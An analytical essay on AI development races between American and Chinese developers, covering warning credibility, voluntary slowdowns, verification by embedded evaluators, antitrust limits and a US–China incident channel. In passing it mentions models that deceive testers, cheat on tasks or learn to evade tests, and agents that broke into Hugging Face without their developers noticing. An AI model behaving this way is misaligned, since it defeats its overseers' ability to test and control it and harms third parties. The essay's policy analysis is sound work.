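People who are warned that AI is dangerous also learn that it is powerful. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt had good reason to fear a German bomb, but the letter also gave him a reason to build one first, and it helped start American government research on an atomic bomb.

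In the payoff example, a small increase in the expected prize can undo the effect of a warning. Suppose a warning raises a developer's estimate of accident losses from 1 to 2.5, but also makes getting ahead of a careful rival seem worth 1 more. The payoff for defecting alone is then 6.5 instead of 5.5. Mutual cooperation gives only 6, so the developer is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

Warnings that explain how a system could fail may avoid some of this problem. A report that a model deceived its testers gives a rival reason to check its own models, but little information about how useful they could be. By contrast, a claim that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world makes it seem both more dangerous and more valuable.

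People may also discount a warning because of who gives it. Suppose a Chinese developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is grave. It expects an independent scientist to give a warning 80% of the time if the danger is grave and 10% of the time if not. A warning from the scientist should raise the developer's estimate to 67%. Now suppose the warning comes from a leading American company that would benefit from stricter rules. The developer expects this company to give a warning 90% of the time if the danger is grave, but also 60% of the time if not. The same warning should raise its estimate only to 27%.

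Many Chinese critics reacted to Amodei's essay this way, seeing a market leader protecting its position. The developer in the example is not being unreasonable, although it could be wrong about how often the company would exaggerate. Repeating the warning would barely help, because a company with something to gain would repeat it too.

A leading company can make its warning more convincing by doing something it would have little reason to do unless it believed the warning, such as accepting a costly delay and letting outsiders confirm it. It could also give its evidence to scientists in several countries and let them publish their findings, including any that suggest the danger is smaller. A Chinese developer would then not have to rely on the company's word.

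## What blocks cooperation when beliefs are accurate?

A developer that cares only about its own gains can have good reason to defect even when it judges the risks correctly and knows exactly what its rivals want. In the earlier example with an accident cost of 2.5, a developer whose rival cuts corners gets −2.5 if it stays careful and −2 if it cuts corners too. If it correctly expects its rival to cut corners, better information will not make it cooperate. Its situation has to change, for example through a law that binds both companies or a reliable way to catch cheats.

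### Restraint that rivals do not match

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause even if competitors did not. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers, and it prevents only the accidents its own models would have caused. If a less careful rival takes the lead during the pause, the total danger might grow. But the old pledge also gave other developers a reason to trust Anthropic, and a promise that depends on what competitors do gives them less reason to.

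Companies can promise to pause if everyone else does. No company then risks falling behind alone, but a single refusal frees all the others from their promise. Anthropic made an offer of this kind in June. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said no safety incident had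 prompted the delay. The delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say they want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also propose a starting point for shared safety standards. Altman has said that OpenAI's own slowdown hurt its competitive position.

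Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Reuters sees the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up.

If a company gave up all help from AI while its rivals kept theirs, it would lose about 7 days of progress during a 14-day wait and about 45 during a 90-day wait. This rough estimate is based on a November finding by METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models and now examines Anthropic's safety practices, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The actual loss would be smaller because the rule covers only the newest model, so staff could keep using older ones. Even so, a company with a lead of a few months could accept the short wait much more easily than the long one.

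It is hard to tell how much Anthropic has given up. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably lost much of its lead of several months as a result. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products during the autumn, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. The rise of about 7% in its share price on the morning the delay became news is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

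Amodei proposes a law that would make every leading developer slow down. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block training or release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, reports that he compares these rules to those for aviation and medicines. He thinks voluntary rules are not enough, because a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. A law also protects careful companies from careless competitors. In the example above, a fine of more than 0.5 for cutting corners would make cooperating the better choice whatever the rival did.

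Some critics consider the outline too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Donald Trump has the opposite objection. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he has declared that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, so he seems unlikely to sign a strict law.

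American legislation would not stop a Chinese developer from training a model in China, so Amodei wants to combine it with tighter controls on chips. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions in any case. If he is right, the rivals that make it hard for Anthropic to hold back are mainly American, and one American law could bind them. The estimate that the best American models lead by only 2.7% suggests a much smaller margin, though a gap in test scores does not show how long a follower would need to catch up.

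### Checking what a rival does

Developers can already check some of what their rivals do. Anyone with access to a released model can test whether it helps with cyberattacks or cheats on its tasks. If the model is open-weight, they can do this without the developer's permission.

A dangerous model may never be released to the public. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Tests of OpenAI's released products would not have covered that model.

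Training is even harder to observe. Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the six-week delay happened, since no outsider saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October provides some indirect evidence. It said that the company had delayed pre-training by more than a month to protect the model better against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something.

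The 14-day wait is at least as hard to check. It does not apply to work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides which projects count as safety work. Many projects are hard to classify because some safety methods also improve performance.

Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's could settle some of these questions. They could compare the planned training date with the actual one, see which projects used the new model during the waiting period, and report incidents that the company would rather not disclose. Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable.

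The evaluators get less access than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz writes that companies let them in but don't give them quite the same access as employees, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that written risk reports can replace inspection, since a company that ignores the purpose of the reports could still produce one that looks fine.

Inspection does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. Take the earlier repeated game with an accident cost of 1, in which two careful developers get 6 each in every round. One that secretly cuts corners gets 7 until its rival finds out, and after that both cut corners and get 1. Let q be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat in any given round, and w the weight a developer puts on the next round. Cheating gains 1 in each round before discovery and loses 5 in each round after it, so cooperating is at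 least as good if

q ≥ (1−w) / (5w)

If w is 0.5, inspectors need to catch cheating only 20% of the time to deter it. If w is 0.2, they need to catch it 80% of the time, and if w is below 1/6, even perfect inspection won't deter it. Verification therefore deters cheating more effectively between companies that expect to compete for years than between companies that expect a final winner soon.

An agreement to slow AI development also needs a way to measure its speed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as for a choice among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

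Perplexity is hard to compare between models because they split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 4,096, so they predict it equally well. If one splits the sentence into four pieces and the other into six, their perplexities are 8 and 4, because 8⁴ and 4⁶ both equal 4,096. Developers could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character, but differences in training data would still make comparisons unreliable.

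Perplexity also measures only the progress made in pre-training. OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity would have barely slowed OpenAI during those years.

Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. The 2016 race model showed that such information can make a race safer or more dangerous. A developer could avoid part of this problem by giving its figures only to evaluators, who would tell rivals whether it had stayed within an agreed limit but not how close it came.

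### Why checks are harder across borders

METR is an American organisation that works inside Anthropic with the company's permission. OpenAI may trust what METR says about Anthropic, but DeepSeek has less reason to. An American developer would have similar doubts about evaluators who answer to the Chinese government.

The two countries could exchange inspectors, but Anthropic delayed its training partly to protect its models from theft. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, so a Chinese inspector with an employee's access would be close to what this protection is meant to prevent. Chinese developers have secrets to protect too, including how they get good results from fewer chips.

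Each country could instead use its own evaluators, who would follow the same published procedure and exchange only their conclusions. This protects trade secrets but doesn't ensure that the evaluators report honestly. Foreign experts could repeat a sample of the tests on a model in a sealed facility, but this would catch only misconduct that shows up in the model itself, not a second training run somewhere else.

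Satellites helped verify the missile defence treaty, and they can also show a large data centre. But they can't show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Chips could report their location or workload, but a foreign buyer may suspect that they report more. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking the location of exported chips to stop smuggling. A device that both sides designed for an agreement might meet less resistance, but Chinese engineers would still want to inspect it before they trusted it.

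### What antitrust law forbids

Even American developers that trust each other may worry about antitrust law, which protects competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever their effects, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

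Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow AI development could count as a restriction of output under antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to produce new capabilities more slowly. If a court agreed and found that the agreement was not part of a wider legitimate collaboration, a safety motive would probably not make it legal.

The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. A judge could apply the same reasoning to AI companies that agreed to compete less because competition had become dangerous.

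Sharing safety findings is different, because each company still decides what to build and when to release it. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical details such as signs of an attack and ways to block it, not prices, costs or business plans. A legal analysis on Mondaq suggests the same approach for flaws in AI models, misuse and incident reports.

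The table shows roughly how American antitrust law would treat different kinds of restraint and cooperation. The details of a real agreement could change that treatment.

| Conduct | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Low | It makes no agreement with a competitor |
| A company admits outside evaluators | Low | It can do this without involving competitors |
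| Companies share flaws, attacks and incidents | Usually low | They can leave out commercial plans |
| Companies do safety research together | Usually low to moderate | It has clear benefits, but plans may leak between competitors |
| Companies agree on tests that every model must pass before release | Uncertain | A test can delay a product or shut out a small competitor |
| Companies agree to slow development or delay releases | High | A court may see a restriction of output |

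Several current and former officials have argued that companies need no special exemption. Mondaq reports four of their views:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He suspects that the leading companies want protection from competitors.
- Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, said that existing laws already cover dangerous products and have no exemption for AI.
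- Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division of the Department of Justice, thinks the law leaves room for coordination on safety. He offered a meeting to any leading AI company with a specific concern.
- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

None of the four endorsed a joint slowdown. Kanter also said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, which is hard to reconcile with the collective action problem. Antitrust officials are used to competitors who raise prices by making less of a harmless product, and have less experience with products that endanger people outside the market.

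In September, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence", as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports. He meant public confidence that AI companies act responsibly. His examples included independent auditors and "safety cases", written arguments that a training run will be safe, which OpenAI now prepares before certain large runs. A company can take these steps alone. Altman did not claim that OpenAI could lawfully agree on a speed limit with Anthropic, so his statement is compatible with Amodei's view that some forms of coordination need government support.

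The belief that antitrust law forbids cooperation on safety is wrong about sharing dangerous flaws or testing models together, and a company that refuses to do either on legal grounds is probably too cautious or looking for an excuse. The belief is much closer to the truth about a joint slowdown. Common release standards, which matter a great deal for cooperation, fall between these cases.

Official guidance could reduce the uncertainty. Companies can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts surveyed opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance would help. One expert feared that without an exemption companies might avoid useful cooperation. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a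 cover for standards that restrict competition.

Guidance does not bind courts, and competitors or customers could still sue. A company that wanted more certainty could ask Congress to impose the waiting period. Developers would then be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a rule, though Ferguson's worry about moats would remain.

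An agreement that included Chinese developers would also raise questions under China's Anti-Monopoly Law, which restricts agreements in which competitors limit the development of new technology or products, with exceptions for some public interests. A waiver from the U.S. government would not determine how Chinese regulators applied that law.

### Export controls and separate industry bodies

Governments can also make cooperation harder on purpose. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills in Congress (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) as a way to slow Chinese rivals. Such measures might make an American slowdown easier, but they also give Chinese developers less reason to join one.

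The United States could offer to ease certain chip controls if Chinese developers accepted inspections, which would give Chinese companies something to gain from cooperation. It could restore the controls if inspectors found cheating. But supporters of the controls would object that a company could break its promise and keep using the chips it had already received. Smaller deliveries over a longer period would reduce that risk but make the offer less attractive.

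Export rules can restrict technical knowledge as well as chips, so a safety researcher at an American company may need legal advice before explaining an unpublished method to a colleague in China. American rules generally exempt published information, so researchers can avoid much of this problem by publishing their findings. But publishing is a poor solution for the most dangerous findings, because a paper that explained exactly how to make a model help with a biological weapon would be as available to criminals as to DeepSeek.

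Industry bodies are also mostly divided by country. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which works on the safety of advanced AI. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and all six companies are American. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Chinese developers made their own safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China.

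American developers have also agreed to establish common standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Altman noted when OpenAI published its perplexity figures. Common standards could help these developers trust each other, but a Chinese developer would have had no part in writing them and would have to judge from outside whether they worked.

There are reasons to keep some of this information within a small group, since a description of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker and companies share less when they do not trust every member. But these reasons do not apply to a common definition of a serious incident or a general warning that models have learned to evade a certain test. American and Chinese industry bodies could exchange these without opening their membership to each other. Scientists from companies in both countries have already worked together on the Singapore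 Consensus, so direct contact is possible when the subject is less sensitive.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The two governments have begun to build their own connection. Xinhua reported that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which they decided to call "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

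Before Trump travelled to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents.

After Trump and Xi met, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. VOA does not mention a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held one.

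An incident channel could be useful even if the two governments agreed on little else. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese bank during a test, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government. A quick message could explain what had happened and help the bank stop the agents. Neither government would have to trust the other much, since Chinese officials could check most of the message against what they saw in the bank's systems.

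The channel connects governments, so a warning has to reach a government before it can cross the border. A developer could also fear that its report would bring a fine at home or give a foreign competitor useful information. Governments could encourage reporting by promising not to punish companies that report promptly and honestly, as aviation authorities sometimes do. A company might then escape punishment for negligence, so the promise would have to exclude reckless conduct.

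What companies would have to report also seems unsettled. In December, Gong Ke was still calling for the two countries to agree on it. Amodei's proposed law would require the leading American developers to report serious incidents, but it is only an outline. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days of discovering them. That deadline may be short enough for an investigation, but it is too long for a warning about agents that are still attacking a bank.

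Even a strict deadline helps only once a company knows that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's researchers were unaware of any problem when their agents broke into Hugging Face.
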